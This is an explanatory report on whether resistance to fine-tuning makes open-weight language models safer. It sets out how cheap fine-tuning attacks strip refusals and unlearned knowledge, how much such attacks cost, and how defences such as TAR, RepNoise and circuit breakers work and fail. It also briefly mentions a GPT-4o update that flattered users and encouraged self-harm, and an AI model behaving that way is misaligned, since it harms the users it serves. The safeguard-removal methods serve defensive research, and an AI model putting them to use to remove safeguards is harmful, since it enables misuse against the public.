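# Resistance to fine-tuning as a measure of safety for open-weight AI models, and how to test it

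## Open weights, fine-tuning and what it means to resist it

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. A model of modest size has about seven billion of them. A fairly short program multiplies and adds these numbers to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets the weights, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines, change it and share the changed copy.

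Open-weight models have benefits, including for safety research. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, let outside researchers run safety studies on a system close to the frontier. But anyone can also train an open-weight model further, which can weaken or remove the developer's safeguards against giving dangerous help. Some researchers therefore build models whose safeguards are meant to survive such training. Fine-tuning resistance is the amount of further training that a safeguard survives.

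### What a developer gives up at release

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, and users send requests over the internet. This gives the company several controls outside the model. It can add filters, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the bad ones. It can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw a faulty version. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

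None of this works for published weights. Anyone who has the file can run it without the filter. The developer can't monitor use, because no traffic passes through its servers, and it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when they wrote and which OpenAI could not take back. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, sees the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as evidence of the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

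That leaves the safeguards inside the weights themselves, and the user can rewrite the weights.

### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. Each example pairs an input with the answer the trainer wants. The training program feeds in the input and computes the probability the model gives to that answer. The loss measures how far off the model is, and is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gives the right next word a probability of 1 in 100, the loss on that word is about 4.6; at 1 in 2, it is about 0.7. The program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall with a small increase in each weight. In one gradient step, the program changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

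Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the whole procedure as a search for the change in the weights that makes the wanted answers most probable. For a batch of $m$ examples, each with standing instructions $s_i$, a user's input $u_i$ and a wanted answer $a_i$, the loss and the simplest form of the step are

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i; \theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

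where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of the nudge. The batch is the group of examples that the computer averages over before it makes a step. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. The seed is the number that starts the random generator, which among other things shuffles the examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different weights.

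With a very low learning rate the model hardly changes, and with a very high one it can lose its fluency along with its safeguard. Meta's official recipe for its Llama-2 models used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128, but anyone who downloads a model can choose other values. To find out what an attacker could achieve, a tester runs a hyperparameter sweep, a systematic search over such settings for the strongest attack.

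Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method. It freezes the original weights and adds to each chosen table of weights $W$ a correction $BA$, the product of two thin tables, and training touches only those. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 there are about 16.8 million numbers to adjust in full fine-tuning. With thin tables 16 columns or rows across, there are about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, name LoRA among the methods that have made tampering more accessible. (Tampering is the wider term, covering any change to a model's weights or internal activations.)

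Research papers usually state resistance in training steps, but the amount of text in a step depends on the batch size, and 1,000 steps is less training than it sounds. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists attack runs of 1,000 steps with 32 or 64 texts in each batch, for a total of 32,000 or 64,000 texts. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) ran for 10,000 steps over 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 30,000 tokens a step. That is a lot of text for a person to gather, but the model under attack had 6.9 billion weights and was originally trained on 550 billion tokens, more than 1,800 times as much.

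The attack is smaller still in computing time. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the 10,000-step attack needs roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100, a standard data-centre chip, would finish that in eight or nine hours at 40% of its peak speed, and the first 1,000 steps in under an hour. Smaller hardware can also be enough. To make an automatic grader, one team fine-tuned a model of about two billion weights on some 15,000 examples in six hours on a single workstation card. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, but they leave open how much the work of obtaining suitable data would hinder an attacker.

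### Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering

Developers have tried to put safety into the weights at different points in a model's making.

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests late in the process, after it has already acquired a great deal of knowledge. They do this by showing it examples of good refusals or by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. This training leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to fine-tune the model to stop refusing and doesn't need to teach it anything about the dangerous subject.

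Unlearning also works on a finished model, but its target is the knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, give a typical recipe, in which training minimises a sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}.$$

The forget term pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous texts towards those of a model with a novice's knowledge. The retain term keeps its activations on harmless texts close to their original values, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The aim is for the model to fail on the hazardous subject even when a user gets past its refusals. Li and colleagues intended the method for models whose weights stay private, and they acknowledge that it does not prevent relearning once the weights are open.

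With pretraining data filtering, the developer intervenes earlier, removing texts on the dangerous subject before training the model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues did this for weapons-related biology, using a list of terms to flag documents and, for some of the data, a second program to judge the flagged ones. In principle, an attacker then has to teach the model the subject. Applying the method to an existing model requires repeating the training. It also doesn't protect against information that a user supplies, and the filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given the relevant text.

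### Resistance is relative to a budget

"This model resists fine-tuning" is an incomplete sentence, rather like "this rope holds". With enough fine-tuning on enough data, any safeguard gives way, as Casper and colleagues state flatly, and the most a developer can hope for is to make the harmful kind onerous. The useful quantity is the recovery cost: the smallest budget at which a modified model regains what the safeguard suppressed. In symbols,

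$$R = \min\{\,c(a) : H(a) \ge \tau,\ \ U(a) \ge (1-\delta)\,U_0\,\}.$$

Here $a$ is a possible attack, $c(a)$ is the resources it requires, $H(a)$ is how harmful the model is afterwards and $\tau$ is the level of harmfulness that counts as a break. The last condition is the utility constraint, where $U_0$ is the model's general ability before the attack and $U(a)$ is its ability afterwards. The attack counts only if the model loses no more than the fraction $\delta$ of its original ability. Hossain and colleagues allow a relative drop of 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They found that without such a limit, an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be of much use.

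Most of the difficulty in this field comes from the minimum in that formula. A successful attack puts an upper bound on the recovery cost, but a failed attack proves much less, because a different learning rate or even a different seed might have worked. So when a defender reports resistance up to some number of steps, that figure holds only for the attacks the defender tried.

Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring what an attack requires. They count tokens, steps, computing power or human effort, and an attack that needs more of one may not need more of the others. A full attack budget would specify all of them, along with the attacker's data and skill and the number of attempts. Qi and colleagues (2024) use safe ratings as a model. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer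 attacks or better equipment, but it is still useful to buyers.

### What WMDP-Bio and StrongREJECT measure

Testers also need a value for $H$, and two measures recur throughout the literature.

WMDP-Bio is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark that Li and colleagues built. Experts wrote multiple-choice questions on topics such as dual-use virology, viral vectors and the history of bioweapons, and removed anything they judged sensitive. The questions can be public because they test knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. Each has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. A low score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge it would need to help build a bioweapon, but a high score does not mean it is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. There is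 some evidence that the public questions are a reasonable proxy. On 122 questions that the team withheld as too sensitive to publish, the two models they tested scored about the same as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

Low WMDP scores call for caution because a model can do badly on the questions and still hold the information in a form that is easy to recover. Qi and colleagues observed in 2024 that WMDP accuracy can be uncorrelated with whether a model has truly unlearned certain categories of knowledge. Because the test is multiple choice, a model may also pick the right answer without having the knowledge, by using some shortcut in the wording. O'Brien and colleagues made altered versions of the test to limit this.

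StrongREJECT measures compliance. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, collected 313 requests that the big developers' models refuse, in six categories that include violence, non-violent crime and disinformation. A second language model grades each answer:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

"Refused" is 1 or 0, and the grader rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, then rescales them to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no content. An answer with 4 for specificity and 5 for persuasiveness gets 0.875. This is a clear improvement on the older method, which searched answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted every other answer as a success. Compared with human ratings, phrase-matching overstated harm by 0.48 on the same scale, while StrongREJECT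 was off by about 0.01 on average. The choice of measure can decide the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), one attack succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase-matching and 2.7% by StrongREJECT's criteria, but the grading model was different, so the original accuracy checks do not apply to it.

StrongREJECT uses only requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the responses would do no harm. A high score therefore shows that a model is willing and coherent, but not that it could help with something hard. The same model can also score high on one of StrongREJECT and WMDP-Bio and low on the other without either score being wrong. A model with refusal training may score high on WMDP-Bio and near 0 on StrongREJECT, while one trained on filtered data may do the reverse.

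### Accidents and adversaries

Whether a given amount of resistance is useful depends on whom it has to stop. Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which is about whether ordinary users of a model will lose the safeguard by accident, from worst-case security, which is about whether anyone can remove it deliberately.

The average case is casual modification, whether accidental or deliberate. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model to serve as a study aid for high-school students. It trusts the original developer's safety work and does not test the model again. The training data is harmless, but fine-tuning on it weakens the safeguard, and some months later the study aid gives a teenager an answer that the original model would have refused. This example comes from Qi and colleagues, whose experiments in 2023 showed that ordinary data can have this effect. A safeguard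 that survived routine training would have prevented the accident. It would also largely stop people who make one low-effort attempt to remove it with standard tools and then give up.

The worst case is a determined adversary who wants to remove the safeguard and will vary the method, try again and spend money. The same 2023 experiments showed that such a person then needed little data or money. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service on ten examples of harmful requests with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. The share of harmful test requests whose answers received the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples and five gradient steps raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%. Both models are long out of date, but much of the later work on resistance is an attempt to make such attacks require more examples, training steps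 and money.

The two problems call for different evidence. If $D$ is the range of things that ordinary users do to a model and $C$ is the adversary's budget, the quantities of interest are

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\,[H(a)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{c(a)\,\le\,C} H(a),$$

the second still subject to the utility constraint. A tester can estimate the average from a fair sample of typical fine-tuning jobs, and one bad result among hundreds barely moves it. For the maximum, one bad result settles the matter, and the tester has to go looking for it. Weights also copy freely, so a single adversary who succeeds can hand the result to people who could never have managed the attack themselves.

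Qi and colleagues report that most stakeholders want both properties but care more about security, because when a model could help cause a catastrophe, a safeguard's main job is to stop adversaries. They also acknowledge that a defence might have some value if it makes attacks harder on average, even if it does nothing for the worst case.

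## The arguments for and against counting fine-tuning resistance as safety

One argument for fine-tuning resistance is that a developer can do little else once the weights are public. Qi and colleagues count safeguards inside the weights among the few that remain. A licence can forbid misuse, but *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) points out that it restrains only people who respect it or whom a court can reach. Restricting access to the weights can also fail. Meta gave its first Llama model only to people who had agreed to its terms, and the weights leaked onto BitTorrent anyway. If someone stole a commercial model's weights, any protection built into them would remain.

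Some advocates also want resistance because it could help keep open models available. Henderson and colleagues warn that if people regularly adapt open models for harmful purposes, regulators may restrict access. Qi and colleagues fear heavy regulation or even a ban, which they think would be a loss to research and the public. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* treats models that are harder to misuse as a first line of defence, alongside a more resilient society and clear thresholds for open release.

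The argument that resistance to fine-tuning prevents accidental loss of safeguards is the easiest to accept, because a defence only has to survive ordinary training. Qi and colleagues regard such protection as progress even if it does nothing against an attacker. Developers who fine-tune a model to make a study aid still benefit if its safeguards survive, even if an expert could strip them in an afternoon.

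Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, presented a study led by Zora Che that compared fine-tuning attacks with prompt-based ones. On 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks brought out more harmful capability than the best of five prompt-based attacks. This supports counting fine-tuning resistance as safety, because a model that withstood fine-tuning would probably withstand prompts too. Casper proposed tamper resistance as a core goal for closed models as well as open ones. But none of the eight defences in the study held against all eleven attacks. The pattern comes from models that tampering could break, and it might not hold for a model hardened specifically against fine-tuning.

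### Raising the cost of misuse

The argument that fine-tuning resistance helps against people who want to remove a safeguard goes back to Henderson and colleagues, and it rests on the resources that harmful fine-tuning requires. Adapting a pretrained model takes less data, computing and talent than starting from nothing, for harmful applications as well as useful ones. Henderson and colleagues proposed removing that advantage for chosen harmful tasks and keeping it for everything else. They called the result a self-destructing model, which was meant to make harmful fine-tuning require so many resources that "an adversary would rather start from scratch".

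They defined the saving in two ways:

$$E_{\text{data}}^{\,n} = \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big), \qquad E_{\text{compute}}^{\,p} = C(\theta^{r}, p) - C(\theta, p).$$

Here $\theta$ is the released model, $\theta^{r}$ is an untrained model with random weights, $D_n$ is a set of $n$ examples of the harmful task, $f$ is a way of adapting a model to it, and $M$ is performance afterwards. The first quantity is how much better an attacker with $n$ examples does by starting from the released model instead of the untrained one. If 100 examples bring the released model to 85% accuracy and an untrained one to 60%, the advantage is 25 points, and a perfect defence would cut it to zero. The second quantity covers attackers with enough data to teach the task even to an untrained model. Starting from the released model saves them computing, so $C$ measures the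 computing needed to reach performance $p$.

Henderson and colleagues tested only the data version, on a very small language model. They tried to stop the model from learning to infer people's gender from their biographies while keeping its ability to identify their professions. After fine-tuning, the blocked model did about as well at inferring gender as an untrained one. The demonstration covered a single pair of tasks, and they said larger models and more complicated settings needed further work.

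The definition also limits what any defence can achieve to the cost of training an equivalent model, because nobody would pay more than that to strip a safeguard. The EA Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts that cost at about $10 million for Evo 2, an open model of DNA sequences. The practical limit may be much lower, because an attacker needs only the part of the training that serves the harmful purpose.

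### What a hundredfold increase buys

Resistance to fine-tuning can still improve safety by making safeguards harder to remove, even if enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, which Casper and colleagues treat as settled. How much it improves safety depends on how much work removal takes and who has to do it.

Take a hypothetical example. Removing the refusals from an undefended model costs $0.50 in computing, and a new defence multiplies that by 100. A hundredfold improvement would look impressive in a research paper, but the bill is now $50. To see whom this stops, let $F(x)$ be the share of would-be misusers who would give up if the cost exceeded $x$. The defence stops an extra share of

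$$F(50) - F(0.50).$$

These people, who would spend fifty cents but not fifty dollars, probably include many who are merely curious and hardly any who are planning a serious crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the many users who lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards and the highly motivated malicious actors who remain a concern.

Computing is only part of the cost, though. Suppose one run in ten succeeds, so the attacker needs ten runs on average, and the work takes 20 hours of skilled time at $50 an hour. An attacker who only wants to remove refusals needs just a few home-made examples, but one who has to teach the model a missing subject needs specialist texts, for which the last column of the table allows $20,000. All the figures are invented.

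| Hypothetical cost | No defence | Computing cost × 100 | Computing cost × 100, and specialist data needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computing, ten runs | $5 | $500 | $500 |
| Skilled work | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Data | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Total | $1,005 | $1,500 | $21,500 |

The hundredfold rise in computing cost increases the total by only about half, because most of the money went on labour. The need for data has a far larger effect, although it doesn't make any single run more expensive. If the defence also cut the success rate to one run in a hundred, failed attempts would raise the computing bill from $500 to $5,000, and the attacker would spend more hours working out what had gone wrong.

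O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the earlier methods in their comparison, but they concede that this "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and expertise to run thousands, and the extra steps cost very little. The researchers place more hope in the difficulty of getting data. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, so they infer that good attack data might cost tens of thousands of dollars. This inference is loose, since part of that money paid for exam questions that an attacker wouldn't need. They also acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the attack's success. And once someone publishes a suitable dataset, later attackers can use it for free.

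Skill is a weakening barrier as well. AI agents can now do much of the engineering involved in fine-tuning, so an attacker can increasingly pay for skill instead of acquiring it. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that computing costs fall over time. It takes estimates from the research group Epoch AI, under which hardware gives about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of about three. Together they make a cost fall by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If $R_0$ is the recovery cost today and $g$ is the yearly factor, then after $t$ years

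$$R(t) = \frac{R_0}{g^{t}}.$$

For a defence to still cost more than $10,000 to break in three years, breaking it today would have to cost about $740,000. If only hardware improved, $27,000 would be enough. The higher figure assumes that fine-tuning attacks get cheaper as fast as training from scratch does, which nobody has shown. Even the lower figure is far above the essay's estimate of about $200 for the longest attacks O'Brien and colleagues ran. A $10,000 cost also might not deter the groups of most concern for biological weapons, since a group that can pay for the laboratory work needed to make a weapon can probably pay that too.

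The cost argument is therefore a sound reason to expect fewer casual misusers, but it is a sound reason to expect fewer biological attacks only if the computing is much more expensive or the data barrier lasts.

### What a burglary rating promises

Qi and colleagues' comparison with safes shows how to make a claim about an attacker's effort precise. A TL-15 certificate means that a safe resisted attack with specified tools for 15 minutes. A claim about fine-tuning resistance likewise has to state the kinds of tampering the testers allowed, the settings they searched, and the limits they set on tokens, computing time and attempts.

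A developer making a claim in this form might say that the model still scored below 35% on WMDP-Bio after the most successful of 200 runs of full or low-rank fine-tuning, each on up to 50 million tokens of specialist biology text. These numbers are invented, but another laboratory could check such a claim, and readers could see what it leaves out, such as longer runs or attacks that don't involve training. Qi and colleagues argue that developers who make a general claim of durability must test it against the whole range of possible changes to the weights, and should narrow the claim if they can't.

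The comparison is less helpful for judging how much the delay is worth. Fifteen minutes can save the contents of a safe because an alarm may bring the police. Someone who has downloaded a model faces no alarm and can start again from a fresh copy after every failure. One successful attacker can also share the modified model with everyone, whereas opening one safe leaves the others shut. The delay therefore helps only if society uses it to prepare other defences, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* accordingly recommends thinking of safeguards as a way to gain time for that work.

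### Choosing another model

Henderson and colleagues noticed a weakness in restricting access to models: it works only if every developer of a comparable model takes part. If one equally capable model is open, attackers can simply use that. The same is true of resistance. Let $\mathcal{M}_k$ be all the models an attacker can get that reach capability $k$ once their safeguards have gone, and let $R_m$ be the recovery cost of model $m$. The attacker's real cost is

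$$R^{*}(k) = \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}_k} R_m.$$

If two open-weight models offer the same capability, and removing the safeguards costs $50,000 for one and $0.50 for the other, an attacker will choose the cheaper one. The stronger defence may work as its makers say and still not make the capability any harder to get.

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) accepts this limit and assumes that an attacker will remove the model's refusals. The method trains the model to give fluent answers with serious mistakes once that has happened. This reduces what the attacker gains, but isn't meant to make the refusals harder to remove. A public, undefended version of the same model makes the defence useless, so Russinovich proposes it only for a first release. This condition is hard to meet in practice because developers often publish a base version, without refusal training, alongside the finished model.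 It also rules out protecting models already in circulation, including thousands that people have modified specifically to disable their safeguards.

The reply depends on how capable the alternatives are. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that bad actors already have open models without guardrails, but that these are weaker than the best proprietary systems. An undefended model can replace a defended one only for tasks it can do itself. If a new open model is more capable than every undefended one, the effort needed to undo its safeguards by fine-tuning is the barrier to the additional capability. Resistance is therefore most useful in the strongest open model of the day, and a developer can estimate how useful by comparing the model with the alternatives, as OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* did for gpt-oss. The benefit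 lasts until another developer releases an equally capable model without the defence. If only the more careful developers adopt a safeguard, it would provide a delay of a few months, perhaps longer if they are well ahead.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) extends the objection to closed models. It argues that restricting open weights leaves the underlying vulnerability in place, because the cheap attack on Llama-2 also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The vulnerability does remain, but a company that runs the fine-tuning itself can inspect the training data and close an attacker's account. An attacker can therefore use the service in place of open weights only when those checks fail.

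### When a good score misleads

Henderson and colleagues listed over-confidence among the risks of their own method. A developer who believes that a model's safeguards will survive may publish weights it would otherwise have kept private. If the belief is wrong, the defence has made things worse by encouraging the release. Developers already reason this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some have pointed to filtering as a justification for releasing weights. For models of proteins, the institute found filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

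If a score helps decide whether a model can be released, developers have a reason to train for the score. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers may be tempted to satisfy evaluations with superficial safeguards. For example, a defence could disrupt one popular training recipe and do well in any test that used only that recipe, while leaving the dangerous knowledge untouched. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, provides a discouraging precedent. Qi and colleagues recall that after a decade of this research, small changes to an attack still regularly defeated defences published at leading conferences.

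Testing only fine-tuning may also be a mistake. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights at all, because manipulating the prompt or the model's internal activations takes far fewer resources. A model could then score very well on fine-tuning resistance and still be easy to misuse. The pattern Casper reported would also fail in that case, because fine-tuning is a good stand-in for other attacks only while nobody has built a defence against fine-tuning alone.

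Qi and colleagues respond that developers should state exactly what protection they offer. A defence against accidental loss can be valuable if its makers present it as that. This works in a research paper, where the conditions appear alongside the result, but less well in a release announcement or a law, where the claim may be shortened to "resists fine-tuning". A narrow claim prevents false confidence only if the people deciding on the release read its limits.

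### Customisation and research

Many people download open weights to change them. A hospital may want a model that uses its own terminology, and a biology department may want one that knows its field in depth. A defence that makes all fine-tuning harder also hinders these users. Henderson and colleagues intended their defence to block only harmful fine-tuning. They showed that their model could still learn a useful task, but they tested just one, which they had also trained it on, and left other useful tasks for later work.

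A defence can make a model worse at harmless tasks related to the forbidden subject, even if no one trains the model further. Qi and colleagues examined a model protected by TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that it will not regain knowledge relevant to bioweapons. They asked it 100 ordinary biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and it frequently answered with nonsense, which would make it useless to a biology teacher however well it resisted attack.

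Safety researchers have their own reason to object, because better resistance can make a model's dangers harder to measure. They often remove safeguards deliberately to find out what a model could do if misused. If a defence blocks their attempts but leaves the capability in place, they may conclude that the model is harmless when a more persistent attacker would be able to use that capability.

Someone also has to decide which uses to block. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements can be biased and should take account of a range of views. Many licences already list forbidden uses. A vaccine researcher can ask the licensor for an exception, but a restriction trained into the weights applies to all users, whatever their purpose.

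The usual reply is to make the blocked area as narrow as possible and direct legitimate users with unusual needs to other models. A developer could also give approved researchers an undefended copy, though with a method like Russinovich's, a single leak of that copy would undo the protection. A defence should be judged by how much more it hinders harmful training than ordinary training. If it makes harmful fine-tuning 100 times as expensive and ordinary fine-tuning 50 times as expensive, it has mostly made the model worse. Every legitimate user also pays the extra cost separately, while attackers need to pay it only once if they share the result.

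### When resistance would count as a safety property

The requirements for preventing accidents are fairly modest, and they don't include showing that the defense could stop an expert from removing the safeguards. After a representative sample of ordinary fine-tuning jobs, a defended model should keep its safeguards more often than an undefended one, and the jobs should still achieve their purpose.

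For resistance to count as protection against deliberate misuse, four conditions would have to hold together:

1. The developer states the tools, the budget and the number of attempts that the claim covers, and skilled people have tried hard to break the defence within those limits.
2. The full recovery cost, including data, skill and failed runs, is more than the people whom the developer wants to stop can or will pay. It stays that high for long enough to be useful.
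3. There is no cheaper way to the same capability, such as an undefended model of equal strength or an attack that needs no training.
4. The model remains useful, and legitimate users can still adapt it at something close to the normal cost.

Whether a model meets the second condition can depend on who is trying to fine-tune it. A total cost of $1,500 might deter most people who want a model to write abusive messages, but it would be a minor expense for a group equipping a laboratory.

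## Training a model to resist fine-tuning: methods, reported results and theoretical limits

In most defences against fine-tuning, the developer trains a finished model a little further before publishing the weights. The developer expects attackers to fine-tune the model on harmful examples, and aims to produce weights on which that fine-tuning works poorly.

### Training against simulated attacks

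Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) on an idea from meta-learning. Meta-learning researchers usually look for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. TAR is a search for weights from which an attacker's training gets nowhere. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training, and then trains the model on the objective

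$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

$\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights an attacker would get by fine-tuning a model with weights $\theta$. The loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high if the attack has undone the safeguard, and it is averaged over a set $\mathcal{A}$ of simulated attacks. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high if the unattacked model has become worse at predicting harmless text or if its internal processing of that text has changed. The two $\lambda$s set how much each loss counts.

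The training has two nested loops. The inner loop copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It then measures $L_{\text{TR}}$ on the attacked copy and computes the gradient. The outer loop discards the copy, averages this gradient over several simulated attacks, combines it with the gradient of $L_{\text{retain}}$, and updates the original weights once. The next round of attacks starts from the updated weights. The experiments on weapons-related knowledge used 750 rounds.

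The outer loop depends on how a small change in the original weights would alter the result of 64 later steps, which takes a lot of computation to calculate exactly. Tamirisa and colleagues simplify this by treating the attack as a fixed shift, $\theta' = \theta + d$. A small change in $\theta$ then changes $\theta'$ by the same amount, so they can apply the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original. The defence therefore relies on an approximation, because a different starting point would also change $d$.

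The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. With the obvious choice, the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps. The loss then fell again, so an attacker who kept training would succeed. For weapons-related knowledge, the team instead rewarded high entropy on hazardous texts after the attack, meaning predictions spread over many possible next words. Training with this loss eventually held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps.

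The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights, and up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. Most attacks ran for 500 steps, and they differed in learning rate, batch size, data and method. On WMDP-Bio, the undefended model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them, whereas the model trained with the best earlier method in the comparison rose to 61.3%. TAR's average scores after the attacks were even lower for chemistry (27.1%) and cybersecurity (28.6%). However, TAR substantially reduced accuracy on the unrelated subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The drop averaged 10.6 percentage points across the three versions and was 12.6 points for the biology version.

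TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the defended model complied with 63.9% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

The 35.2% for biology is an average, but an adversary needs only the most effective attack. The average would have been about the same if 21 of the 26 attacks had left the model at 28% and the other five had restored it to 65%. Tamirisa and colleagues report that nearly all the attacks ended close to chance, but also that resistance varied when attacks used methods such as LoRA or learning rates unlike those in the simulations. They added some of the attacks to the test after those attacks broke earlier versions of TAR. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it means they partly designed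 the final version to pass this test.

According to the first abstract, posted in August 2024, the safeguards survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The version published in 2025 changed "thousands" to "hundreds", which is consistent with the 500-step default. Outside re-tests have since produced less favourable results.

### Changing how the model represents harmful text

As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations or a representation, from which the later layers work out the next word. Refusal training largely leaves the representations of harmful text in place. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove the information in them, so that an attacker would have less to build on. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

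$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

The first term is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. The middle term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. If they matched the noise perfectly, they would contain no information about the text that produced them. The last term is the prediction loss on harmful text, which training raises because of the minus sign.

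RepNoise needs its noise term because raising the loss on harmful text mostly changes the last few layers and leaves the harmful information in earlier layers intact. Without the noise term, the defence failed against all but the weakest attacks. When RepNoise was applied with the first ten layers frozen, the model's harmfulness score after an attack was 0.73, compared with 0.08 for the full version after the same attack. These experiments are good evidence that a defence has to change the early layers.

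The main test of RepNoise compared Llama-2-7b-chat with and without the defense. Each version was fine-tuned on 1,000 or 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories, at three learning rates. A classifier then scored the models' answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Both versions scored 0.05 before fine-tuning. After the six attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74 and the defended one between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise reduced general ability only slightly, by about one point on MMLU and two on a set of school science questions, and the model still learned harmless tasks as well as before.

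The same paper reports that higher learning rates and more data still defeated RepNoise, and that it could fail when the attacker's questions came from a different dataset, even a similar one. Harmless fine-tuning may also weaken the defence. After the model was fine-tuned on one ordinary dataset, the same attack took it to 0.27, compared with 0.08 before.

Circuit breaking changes the activations in a more targeted way. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train the model so that its activations on harmful text point in a direction perpendicular to their original one. If $h_0$ is the original model's activation and $h$ the new one, the two losses are

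$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h_0\cdot h}{\|h_0\|\,\|h\|}\right) \ \text{on harmful text}, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \|h_0 - h\| \ \text{on harmless text}.$$

The fraction is 1 if the two activations point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, and moving them further apart does not lower the loss any more. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts until both losses count equally. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, its activations no longer lead to a coherent continuation.

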